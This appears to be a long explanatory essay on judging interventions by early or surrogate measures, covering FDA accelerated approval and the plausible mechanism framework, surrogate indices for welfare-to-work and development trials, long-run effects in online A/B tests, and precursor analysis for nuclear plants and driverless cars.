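By 31 August 2025, 31 cancer indications with accelerated approval had been withdrawn in the United States, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. For 23 of them, the original evidence was a trial without a control group. Tumour shrinkage, the early step in the causal chain, occurred in an average of 32% of patients in those trials, and in 66% in the trial with the highest rate. Withdrawal took 5.0 years on average and 10.1 years at the longest.

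Accelerated approvals outside cancer have often stayed unresolved for years. Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, followed 38 drugs that first received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. By the end of 2020, the FDA had converted 19 of the 28 cancer drugs to full approval, but only 3 of the 10 drugs for other diseases. Confirmatory trials were positive for 19 of the 22 converted drugs, but for 14 of those 19 the trials measured only surrogates. The American public insurance programmes had spent about $68 billion on the 38 drugs, 59% of it on drugs whose confirmatory trials measured surrogates.

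Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, used health records to count the patients affected by five withdrawn approvals. Between approval and withdrawal (a median of 46 months), these drugs made up 1,361, or 26%, of the treatments that eligible patients started. The table shows four of the five approvals. The fifth, nivolumab for small cell lung cancer, was withdrawn before the negative trial was published.

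| Drug and cancer | Negative trial published | Indication withdrawn | Share of treatment starts before the trial | Share between trial and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab, bladder | February 2018 | March 2021 | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Pembrolizumab, stomach | June 2018 | July 2021 | 71.4% | 38.6% |
| Nivolumab, liver | October 2019 | July 2021 | 55.6% | 20.3% |
| Atezolizumab, breast | July 2021 | September 2021 | 24.1% | 8.6% |

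Doctors reacted faster than the formal process, and use of all four drugs fell sharply once the negative trial was out. But pembrolizumab still made up more than a third of the treatments that eligible stomach cancer patients started in the following three years. These figures measure exposure rather than harm, since some patients may have done as well as they would have on standard treatment, though they still risked side effects from a drug with no confirmed advantage. Parikh and colleagues could study only the five withdrawn indications with enough data, so the 26% may not apply to others.

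### The plausible mechanism framework

Accelerated approval assumes there are enough patients for a confirmatory trial. Nobody can run a randomised trial of a drug that suits only one child. In February 2025 an infant with CPS1 deficiency, a severe genetic disorder, received a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutation. Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then two of the FDA's leaders, used his case to argue for a new approach in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025), and the agency issued draft guidance in February 2026.

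The draft is the closest regulatory counterpart to theory-based evaluation. As the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), it has five main elements:

- The disease has a known cause, such as a specific genetic mutation.
- The therapy acts on that cause or on something close to it in the disease process.
- Researchers know how the disease develops in untreated patients.
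- Tests confirm that the therapy reached its target, for example that it edited the gene.
- Patients improve.

The first two requirements establish the theory, and the test of the target checks an intermediate step. The untreated course of the disease takes the place of a control group. The framework also requires clinical improvement, which is the final outcome or at least an early part of it, so in this respect it requires more than accelerated approval does. However, according to the HHS announcement of the draft, a biomarker can replace clinical improvement if researchers have established that it predicts benefit.

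The legal standard for approval stays the same. The FDA would still require one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. But that study could be the first in which anyone takes the drug, and it could compare patients with records of past patients instead of a randomised control group. Approval could be regular or accelerated.

The strength of such a study's evidence depends mostly on how much untreated patients vary. If only 1% of untreated patients ever improve as much as the one treated patient did, that single success is hard to attribute to chance. If 30% of untreated patients with another disease improve that much, three successes in three treated patients would occur by chance 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), making them weaker evidence than the one success in the first disease.

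The FDA has relied on such comparisons before. *External controls for rare disease drug development* describes the agency's 2020 approval of risdiplam for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The FDA compared treated babies with records of untreated ones for the form that begins in infancy, but had a placebo-controlled trial for the form that begins later.

The best argument for the framework is that without it these patients would usually have no approved treatment, since a randomised trial will never happen. The causal theory is also much stronger than it was for premature heartbeats or HDL cholesterol. If a single mutation causes a disease, correcting it early enough should help. Teresa Buracchio, head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, called the mechanisms "very plausible, or maybe even probable", as quoted in BioSpace's *Post-Makary, new rare disease framework faces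 fresh uncertainty*.

Critics disagree about whether the framework is too loose or too strict. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe, in Penn LDI's *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), support it for treatments that suit one or a few patients. They worry about its spread, because FDA officials have said publicly that it could also apply to common diseases. They are right to worry, because common diseases seldom have a single known cause and have enough patients for a randomised trial. Torcetrapib reached its target, but a large trial was needed to discover that it raised the death rate.

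Patient groups have the opposite complaint. According to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help*, they say that the rarest diseases, for which the framework is most needed, often lack good records of untreated patients. They also fear that it favours drugs that produce dramatic recoveries over those that only slow a decline. The National Organization for Rare Disorders wants the FDA to let patients serve as their own controls.

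That would be reasonable for a disease in which untreated patients never recover. In a disease that fluctuates, regression to the mean could be mistaken for a benefit, because families are likely to seek an experimental treatment when their child is sickest. ISPE (2026), a society of researchers who study the effects of drugs in large populations, adds that truly untreated patients are often impossible to find, since most receive some kind of care, which changes over time.

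Treatments for single patients also make it easy to select the successes. Suppose that doctors try 20 useless treatments, each on one patient, and that each patient has a 5% chance of improving anyway. The chance that at least one treatment looks successful is 64%. If only that case reaches the FDA or a medical journal, it will look impressive. In a comment to the FDA, Gentry, Chen and Yu (2026) stress the importance of mandatory data sharing, which would let others see the failures too.

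The FDA went further in October 2026 with draft guidance on individualised gene editing, which would let a company obtain one licence for a family of treatments and set limits in advance on how they may differ. According to BioSpace's *New FDA draft guidance doubles down on expediting approvals*, the company could then add a treatment for another mutation without a new clinical trial if the treatment falls within those limits and laboratory tests show adequate safety and activity.

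For these added treatments, a laboratory result replaces the final outcome as evidence. The inference is fairly strong when the gene, the editing tool and the delivery method all stay the same. But part of the tool must change to match the new mutation, and the changed part may edit the genome in unintended places. Experience with earlier patients can't rule out such edits, so researchers have to test for them in the laboratory.

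None of this is settled policy, and the FDA labels its February guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), a draft that is "not for implementation". Makary and Prasad left the agency in the spring, but their successors have continued the work. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), in the year before the draft the FDA refused several treatments for rare diseases with this kind of evidence and asked for randomised trials instead. A public consultation on a wider framework for rare diseases runs until 11 December 2026 (Legal 500, *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers*, 2026).

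### What makes a provisional decision correctable

A simple calculation shows why the speed of correction matters. Let p be the share of early approvals that are for good drugs, t the number of years by which early approval brings a good drug forward, and w the number of years that a bad one stays in use. Let g be the yearly benefit of a good drug and h the yearly harm of a bad one. If both kinds have about the same number of patients, early approval does more good than harm when

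p × g × t > (1 − p) × h × w

Liu and colleagues found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the period they studied. Suppose that half of the drugs are good and that early approval saves three years. If bad drugs are withdrawn after 9.9 years, early approval is worthwhile only if a good drug does at least 3.3 times as much good per year as a bad one does harm. If they are withdrawn after 3.6 years, 1.2 times is enough. The regulator can shorten the time to withdrawal without knowing in advance which drugs are bad.

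A confirmatory trial is easier to complete if it is already under way when the regulator grants approval. After approval, patients can get the drug without risking assignment to a control group, and the company has less to gain from finishing the trial. Of the 16 drugs in Skydel and colleagues' sample that the FDA had not converted to regular approval by the end of 2020, 9 still had no completed confirmatory trial. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

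Deadlines for confirmatory trials do little if nothing happens when companies miss them. The FDA gave the companies in that sample a median of 49 months to complete their trials, and Skydel and colleagues cite earlier research in which such deadlines were often more than twice as long as the trials needed. Companies still miss them; in the more recent American count, 18 of the 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation were overdue. An overdue drug stays on the market unless someone acts, so the company benefits from delay. If approvals lapsed on a fixed date unless the evidence had arrived, companies would have a reason to finish on time, but patients could lose a useful drug because its trial was slow.

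The power to withdraw an approval is also hard to use. Skydel and colleagues list the burden of proof on the FDA and resistance from patients and doctors among the obstacles. That resistance is likely to grow as more people come to depend on a drug. Edward Cliff, a co-author of the study of 46 approvals, warned in the AACR release that once the FDA converts an approval, it gives up much of its leverage to remove the drug or get further trials finished. The regulator should therefore keep an approval provisional until the question that made it provisional is answered.

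The main reason for a rule against using one surrogate to confirm another is that the second may leave the original doubt unresolved. If the doubt was whether tumour shrinkage leads to longer life, measuring the tumour again doesn't resolve it. The rule could allow an exception for a surrogate that has predicted treatment effects on survival across many trials, as recurrence has in earlier-stage colon cancer. The regulator and the company should agree on the exception before the trial starts, so that neither can choose the measure after seeing which one improved.

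The plausible mechanism framework would need substitutes for some of these safeguards. A confirmatory trial may be impossible when a treatment has only a handful of patients, so the later evidence has to come from following each of them for years. Arnold & Porter expect the FDA to require safety data after approval, and effectiveness data where the benefit may fade, but the draft leaves the details open. Withdrawing an approval is also less useful here because patients can't reverse a gene edit the way they can stop taking a cancer drug. Withdrawal protects only patients who have not yet been treated.

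## Social programmes and online experiments followed over years

Drug regulators usually have to predict one thing, such as survival, from another, such as the size of a tumour. People who run job programmes and websites can often measure the outcome itself within weeks, such as whether participants have jobs or users return, but they cannot yet tell whether the effect will last. In some cases, researchers kept measuring for months or years, so we can compare the early results with the later ones.

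### A job programme whose effect faded

The San Diego programme that policy circles praised after two years was the Saturation Work Initiative Model. It began in July 1985, according to ASPE, a policy office in the US health department. Pathways to Work, a US government database of evaluations, gives five-year results for 3,210 single parents on welfare. In the sixth quarter of the study, 35.6% of the programme group had a job, compared with 27.5% of the control group, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. At the end of the fifth year, the figures were 32.3% and 32.0%. By this measure, almost all of the early difference had faded, although Weiss wrote only that some of it had.

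The employment gap closed because employment fell by 3.3 points in the programme group and rose by 4.5 points in the control group. More than half of the change therefore came from the control group, which had received no help from the programme. The programme seems to have brought forward jobs that many participants would have found anyway.

Earnings followed a similar pattern. The programme group earned $163 more per person than the control group in the sixth quarter, but only $148 more in the whole of the fifth year, which is less than 25% of the earlier rate even before adjusting for inflation. Its share of people on welfare was 7.5 percentage points lower after 18 months and 0.9 points lower just after the fifth year, by which time the control group's share had halved.

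The result at 18 months would have badly misled an evaluator who wanted to know whether the programme led to steady work. It was a better guide to whether the programme raised total earnings over five years, because participants keep what they earned early on, whatever happens later.

An effect can also shrink because conditions change for everyone. PROMISE, an American initiative to help young people with disabilities into work, had minimal effects after five years, according to Mathematica's *Five-Year Impacts from Major Youth Transition Program Reveal Important Lessons*. It had been on track for larger effects. The evaluators suggest the COVID-19 pandemic as one explanation, because more than half of the participants reached their five-year follow-up during the stay-at-home orders and economic downturn. If they are right, even a perfect analysis of the early results would have led to the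 wrong forecast.

### Predicting nine years of employment from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested whether their surrogate index could have predicted this kind of fading. They used data from GAIN, a Californian programme for welfare recipients. The data cover employment and earnings for nine years after evaluators randomly assigned people in the late 1980s.

Athey and colleagues treated Riverside as the new experiment, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, as if they didn't know its outcomes after the first few quarters. For the older records they used 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored who had been in the programme. They used these records to estimate how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt related to average employment over the nine years, and then applied that relation to Riverside.

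The Riverside programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares two ways of predicting this figure. One treats the average effect so far as permanent, and the other uses the index.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Prediction from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
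| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index was wrong by 0.3 points and the simple average by 5.3. For earnings, the index predicted a gain of $239 a quarter, close to the true gain of $249. The index's standard error for employment was 35% smaller than that of the direct nine-year estimate, because the index leaves out later fluctuations unrelated to the programme.

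The prediction is easier because the nine-year average includes the first six quarters, which account for about 2 of the 6.4 points. But the index was also close for the remaining thirty quarters, where it in effect predicted an average gain of 5.0 points and the true figure was 5.3.

The choice of six quarters is a bigger problem. After one quarter the index was further from the truth than the simple average, and after a year it was still 1.7 points too low. Athey and colleagues know that six quarters were enough because they had data for all 36, but an evaluator at the time could not have known when to stop waiting.

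The full data also made it possible to test the assumptions behind the index. Surrogacy looked acceptable with six quarters of data. Among people with the same early record, those in the programme later worked only 0.4 points more than those outside it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Comparability failed, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early record, a gap too large to put down to chance. The prediction probably held up because a gap that is about the same for everyone cancels out when the evaluator subtracts the control group's average from the programme group's.

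If an evaluator drops either the surrogacy or the comparability assumption, six quarters of data cannot show whether the programme raised or lowered employment. The effect could be anywhere from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4 without surrogacy, and from a loss of 7.6 points to a gain of 19.4 without comparability. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. The evaluator of a new job programme could then look up how many quarters of data were enough for similar programmes.

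### Nine trials in developing countries

One success in one state could be luck. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise with nine randomised trials in development economics that had followed people for 5 to 20 years. The programmes included deworming in Kenya, psychotherapy in Pakistan, cash grants in Uganda and Sri Lanka, and payments to families who met certain requirements in Colombia and Mexico.

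For each trial, Bernard and colleagues calculated the true late effect, then hid the late outcome, predicted the effect from earlier survey rounds and compared the prediction with the true effect. A trial with five survey rounds allows ten comparisons, since each later round can be predicted from each earlier one. They tried several ways of building the index, from a regression on the single most closely related early outcome to machine learning.

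All the methods' predictions were too low on average, underestimating positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much an outcome varies between people.) If a programme's true effect were 0.10 standard deviations, an error of that size would halve the estimate. Bernard and colleagues think the main causes are that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes worked and that the predictive models were biased.

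The error was no smaller when the model predicted people's late outcomes more accurately in the older data. This is a problem for evaluators, because accuracy in older data is one of the few things they can check before the late results arrive. There was some evidence that the error was smaller for simpler programmes. It remained unclear whether the error grows with the length of the forecast.

As in California, the index gave more precise estimates than the trials, with standard errors 52% as large on average. This precision is useful if the estimate is close to the truth, but it can make a wrong estimate look certain.

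Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is risky for any single programme, because predictions that are too low on average can still be too high in some cases. In the comments on a 2023 forum post by the Global Priorities Institute, Jojo Lee and Bernard, Bernard explained that the underestimate is an empirical finding, and that it could come from predictions being pulled towards zero in a set of programmes that mostly helped people. If so, the index would also underestimate the damage done by a harmful programme, and treating it as a lower bound would make an evaluator too optimistic.

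### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Online companies can make such comparisons hundreds of times. They test most changes in A/B tests, which show different versions of a product, called arms, to randomly chosen users. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 1,098 arms from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They asked whether an index based on the first 14 days would have led to the same decisions as the effect measured over 63 days. The index used only early values of the outcome that Netflix wanted to predict.

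The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because most changes to a mature product do very little. About four-fifths of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no detectable effect" would have matched about four-fifths of them. The 95% is also approximate. Zhang and colleagues report that 86.5% of the index's results and 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. If both figures cover the same comparisons, the two methods cannot have agreed more than 92.5% of the time.

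It is harder to identify the changes that Netflix would want to launch, which are those with a significant positive effect over 63 days. The index found 65% of them (its recall). Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% had a significant positive effect over 63 days (its precision). The paper's abstract can be read as calling both figures recall, but its main text makes clear that the 79% is precision. The other 21% of launches would have had no confirmed benefit, but none turned out to be significantly harmful.

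Two-week tests may still be worthwhile for Netflix even if they miss a third of the good changes, because it could run up to four times as many tests in the same period. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would need only about 53% more tests to make up for the changes it missed (1 ÷ 0.65 is about 1.5). This assumes that extra tests cost little, that the company has enough good ideas left to test, and that the benefits of separate changes add up. The argument doesn't apply to a government assessing one job programme, because it can't make up for a wrong answer by running more programmes.

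Chance probably makes the agreement look closer than it is. The same members supplied both the 14-day data and the 63-day result, so a group that happened to contain more keen viewers would do better on both even if Netflix had changed nothing. *Evaluating for the long term*, the paper from a 2026 workshop on this problem, warns of the same bias when companies compare early and late effects across many tests. One remedy is to split the users in each test at random and then measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

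An index may be more useful when the early value of the final outcome is clearly misleading. For *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues worked with the *Boston Globe*. In 2018 the newspaper offered some digital subscribers a price of $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The offer immediately cost the newspaper up to about $15.50 per subscriber, while any benefit from keeping subscribers would come later. A manager who judged the offer by early revenue might have rejected it for everyone.

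Yang and colleagues instead combined six months of data on revenue and reading into an index, and used it to choose which subscribers should get a discount. The experiment covered about 45,000 people. Once the 18-month revenue was known, they detected no difference between choices based on the index and choices based on the actual revenue, and they could rule out a large loss from using the index. Choices based on simple short-term measures did worse.

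### Changes that raise activity now and lower it later

The 26 experts at the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* came from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. They broadly agreed that effects seldom change sign between the short run and the long run, and that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they make better stories. Microsoft's experimenters reported in 2012 that they could not find a test in which a significant effect had later become significant in the opposite direction.

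They said reversals are more common with three kinds of change. The first is a change to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of content. The second is aggressive charging in games, which brings in money at first but drives players away. The third is a price change on a site such as Airbnb, where how far ahead guests book can distort a short test.

Most of the public examples concern quality.

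| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking of posts | More activity by most measures after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
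| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

The first of these was a holdout, a group of users whom a company keeps on a different version for a long time to measure lasting effects. Facebook chose the users at random and ranked the posts they saw using fewer signals of quality. The most important signals were those against clickbait and "adsfarm" content. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items than everyone else, but after two years they were less active overall.

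The test gave the wrong result even though it ran for a month, while most online tests last two weeks or less. The likely reason is a side path, in which a feed full of clickbait attracts clicks but gradually gives people less reason to return.

The early results for the Facebook notifications and the YouTube ranking were misleading in the other direction, since a company that trusted them would have abandoned a good change. In all four cases, quality and early activity moved in opposite directions. Companies can often recognise changes of this kind before testing them, and could reserve their longest tests for them.

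An effect can change enough in size to alter a decision even if its sign stays the same. Badges that Pinterest tested raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At the music service Pandora, the effect of changing the number of advertisements was more than twice as large after a year as after two months. The novelty of a change can inflate its effect in the first few days, and the experts disagreed about how often this leads to a wrong decision.

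One of them also described how such a measure could be gamed. A company might find that past changes which raised activity on day 7 also raised it on day 60. A team that wants a good result could then send every user a notification every seven days. Many would open the app on day 7 because of it, but this would be no sign that they found the product more useful or would still be using it two months later.

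### Changes that stay in place

The GAIN programme gave people help for a limited time, and the question was how long the benefit lasted. But a new app design is meant to be permanent, so it continues to affect users after the test ends. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, show why this biases the ordinary surrogate index. The index predicts outcomes for people who used the app more in the first few weeks and then went back to the old design, so it leaves out any later effects of the new design.

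Huang and colleagues get round this by predicting one period at a time. They use the short test to estimate how the new design and a user's behaviour in one period together affect behaviour in the next. They then apply this estimate repeatedly to project the effect into later periods. In two experiments on the Chinese social network WeChat, each with more than a million users, this reduced the bias by an average of 59.8% compared with two simpler methods, one of which was based on the assumption that the effect would stay constant. The method depends on the estimated relationship staying the same after the test, so it could miss a slow loss of trust like the one that probably affected Facebook's users.

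Another approach is to learn from how the effects of earlier changes developed. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, collected 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and used the first 20 days of each to predict its effect on day 55. If the assumptions of the surrogate index held and the relations were linear, the effect of a change would develop over time in the same way as customers' ordinary behaviour. The two developed differently, and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.000023).

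They therefore ignored ordinary behaviour and looked for past experiments whose effects had followed a similar path in the first 20 days. They then used the late effects of those experiments to make the prediction. Choosing similar experiments mattered because, for about 77% of the roughly 1,000 measures they tested, the relation between early and late effects differed significantly between the closest experiments and the rest. The method predicted more accurately than simplified versions of the surrogate index. Hartog and colleagues could not compare it with the full index because they had only daily averages, not individual customers' records.

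### Why the online record is favourable to early measures

Netflix's good results owe a lot to the fact that its early measure was the final measure taken sooner. The first 14 days made up 22% of the 63-day average, so the early data already contained part of the final result. A doctor who predicts survival from the size of a tumour doesn't have this advantage. The workshop experts found that the short-run version of the final measure is often hard to improve on, but they usually judged it by whether it led to the same decision, which is easier than getting the size of the effect right. They also listed cases where it does badly, including rare events such as travel bookings.

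Most online changes are also small, so failures of comparability do little damage, and a company can usually reverse a bad launch within days. The experts expect short-run measures to do badly in cases such as new products and radical redesigns. The same weakness appears in a social programme, Riverside, where the early effect on employment was so large that the limits calculated without assuming comparability were very wide.

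Large platforms also have many past experiments of the same kind. Those with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 tests a year, and Netflix could build its index from similar tests or from the same members' behaviour before the test. Companies without many past experiments have to rely on ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, predictions based on such records were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even after elaborate statistical corrections.

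Yet even the large platforms have few long experiments, and these are not typical. Teams stop tests early when the effect is very large, whether good or bad, and obviously harmful changes rarely run long enough to show late effects. The experts' judgement that reversals are rare therefore rests mostly on moderate and promising changes, and they acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. The trials that Bernard and colleagues studied may have a similar bias, because researchers are more likely to pay for a ten-year survey if the early results were interesting.

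The experts concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, but they did not mean that every change needs one. Even a few long experiments can show whether an index is accurate for a given kind of change. To run one without delaying a launch, a company can give the new version to most users and keep a small random group on the old one.

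## Near misses and other precursors in operating systems

Operators of nuclear plants and driverless car fleets try to prevent accidents so rare that years may pass without one. A longer experiment is therefore little help, and they have to rely on events they can observe more often, such as equipment failures and near misses.

### How much operation a clean record requires

Suppose that each of n independent trials has the same small probability p of an accident. The probability of no accident in all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n trials without an accident, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would have made such a clean record only 5% likely:

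(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

In the United States, about one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. A company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars are no worse. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, cite 275 million miles, which corresponds to a death rate slightly above one per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to cover 300 million miles, and the company would probably have changed their software many times by then.

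The test would also often fail cars that should pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of covering 300 million miles without a death, and a fleet ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. In civil aviation, where the target for catastrophic failures is at most one per billion flight hours, the same test would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure.

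### What a precursor adds

A precursor is an observed event that is a step on the way to an accident. For accidents that happen by way of a given precursor,

accident rate = precursor rate × probability of an accident given the precursor

Suppose a fleet has a certain kind of near miss once every 100,000 miles, and one in 1,000 of these ends in a death. The fleet will average one such death per 100 million miles. After 10 million miles it will have had about 100 near misses, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20%, but probably no deaths.

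Researchers must estimate the probability that a precursor leads to an accident separately from the number of precursors. Nuclear engineers calculate this probability from a model of the plant, while road-safety researchers compare past counts of near-crashes and crashes.

### How close a reactor came to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which estimates how likely an event at a nuclear plant was to damage the reactor core. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. The programme later estimated that the Davis-Besse event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage.

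The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain events, and reviewers screen out about 85% of the reports. For the rest, analysts use a computer model of the plant that contains failure probabilities for its equipment and staff. They set the probability of whatever went wrong to 1 and calculate the chance that further failures would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but wasn't needed during that time, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the NRC calls it "significant" if the result is at least 1 in 1,000.

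On 10 August 2020, a windstorm damaged all six of the Duane Arnold plant's outside power sources, and the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down, so it needs cooling water. Two emergency diesel generators were already running and took over. That night, debris blocked a strainer in the water supply that cooled one of the generators, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned after about 25 hours. The core was not damaged, and inspectors found no violations that were more than minor.

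The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) set the probabilities of the power loss and the blocked strainer to 1 and treated a fire pump as unavailable because it was under maintenance. The resulting chance of core damage was 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 1,250, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500.

The most likely route to core damage accounted for about 35% of the total probability. In this route, both generators would fail, then both turbine-driven systems that could still pump water into the reactor would fail, and nobody would restore power within 30 minutes. The analysts estimated its probability at 0.00023. They also estimated a 2% chance that operators would let the water rise too high and flood the turbines of both systems. If flooding was the main way both systems could fail, the chance of both generators failing was about 1%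 (0.00023 ÷ 0.02 ≈ 0.012).

Much of the estimate depends on steps that never happened. The plant also had portable pumps and generators for extreme events, and without them the estimate would have been about ten times higher. If staff were five times more likely to make mistakes with this equipment than the model assumed, the estimate would more than double. The storm did not test the assumed error rate, because managers decided to leave the equipment where it was.

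Other plants could still act on the analysis. The NRC (2021) examined eight of them for a similar combination of power loss and debris. It found no need for immediate orders but told all operators which measures would reduce the risk most, including a way to bypass a blocked strainer and extra generators that do not depend on the same cooling water.

The accident record provides a rough check on the models. Adding up the estimated probabilities that each precursor would lead to a core-damage accident gives the expected number of such accidents. The total for significant precursors from 1973 until Three Mile Island is about 0.9, and one accident happened. The total for those since then is about 0.1, and none happened. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one accident is a tiny sample and two events, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco, account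 for 0.7 of the first total.

The number of precursors is a poor measure of risk. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk. A plant operator could prevent dozens of small events and hardly change the chance of an accident. Counting precursors of a particular kind can still provide a useful warning. Sixteen precursors in three years involved failed emergency generators, matching the highest three-year total in the programme's history, although the ten-year trend was not statistically significant.

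### Near-crashes on the road

Road-safety researchers have long counted traffic conflicts, situations in which road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. A near-crash is a conflict in which someone avoids the collision at the last moment. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, used data from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers with cameras and sensors. They defined a near-crash as an event that required braking, steering or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits. They had 760 near-crashes but only 68 crashes, although they counted any contact that measurably transferred energy as a crash, even at low speed.

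Each additional near-crash was associated with a 1.23-fold increase in a driver's crash rate. Crash and near-crash counts were also correlated across conditions, with an R-squared of 0.97 for lighting and 0.99 for weather, but only 0.50 for traffic density. The two highest figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from only a few categories and because most driving happens in good weather, which raises both counts in that category.

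The number of near-crashes per crash also varied with traffic density, road shape and road surface, so using one ratio everywhere would make some predictions wrong, which is a failure of comparability. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* proposes predicting the ratio from the circumstances of each event. Its predictions matched the observed crashes reasonably well, but the test included only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

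Crashes and near-crashes differed most clearly in how often the driver reacted. Drivers reacted in 95% of near-crashes and 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near-crashes but in only 5 of 14 crashes. The difference is partly due to the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues argue that near-crashes can still be used to study risk, because a failure to react is not itself a risk factor. But some risk factors, such as drowsiness, may work by preventing a reaction, and near-crashes will then understate their danger.

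When Guo and colleagues pooled near-crashes with crashes, their estimates of how much each factor raised the risk became more precise but were always lower than with crashes alone. They suggest treating the pooled estimate as a lower bound. That is sensible for deciding which dangers to tackle first, though the pattern comes from 68 crashes.

Using near-crashes to judge a new safeguard is riskier. Suppose 100 emergencies lead to 10 crashes and 90 near-crashes, and automatic braking then turns eight of the crashes into near-crashes. Near-crashes rise from 90 to 98 even though crashes fall by 80%. An evaluator who counted only near-crashes would wrongly conclude that automatic braking had made driving more dangerous.

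A later Virginia Tech study, *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes*, also supports using near-crashes to study crash risk, specifically for events of high or moderate severity.

### Indicators that can prove a safety claim false

The safety case for a driverless car (the structured argument that it is safe enough) contains many claims that engineers can test before anyone is hurt. Koopman (2021) gives the example "System avoids pedestrians". That claim depends on narrower ones: the car detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot steer around them.

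ANSI/UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that Philip Koopman helped develop, calls for safety performance indicators to monitor such claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines each indicator as a measurement compared with a threshold and tied to a particular claim. If the measurement breaches the threshold, the claim is false.

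Suppose a company claims that its cars miss no more than one pedestrian in 100,000, and the fleet then misses five of the first 100,000 it meets. If the claim were true, the chance of five or more misses would be less than 0.4%. Most of the five people were probably on the pavement and in no danger, but the company now knows that part of its safety case is wrong. The car may still be safe enough if another sensor compensates for the misses, but the company would have to support that argument.

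Meeting the threshold is much weaker evidence, because the other claims may be false or the safety case may have left out a hazard. Companies also have a lot of freedom to choose thresholds. According to UL, the standard does not define pass or fail criteria for safety or acceptable levels of risk.

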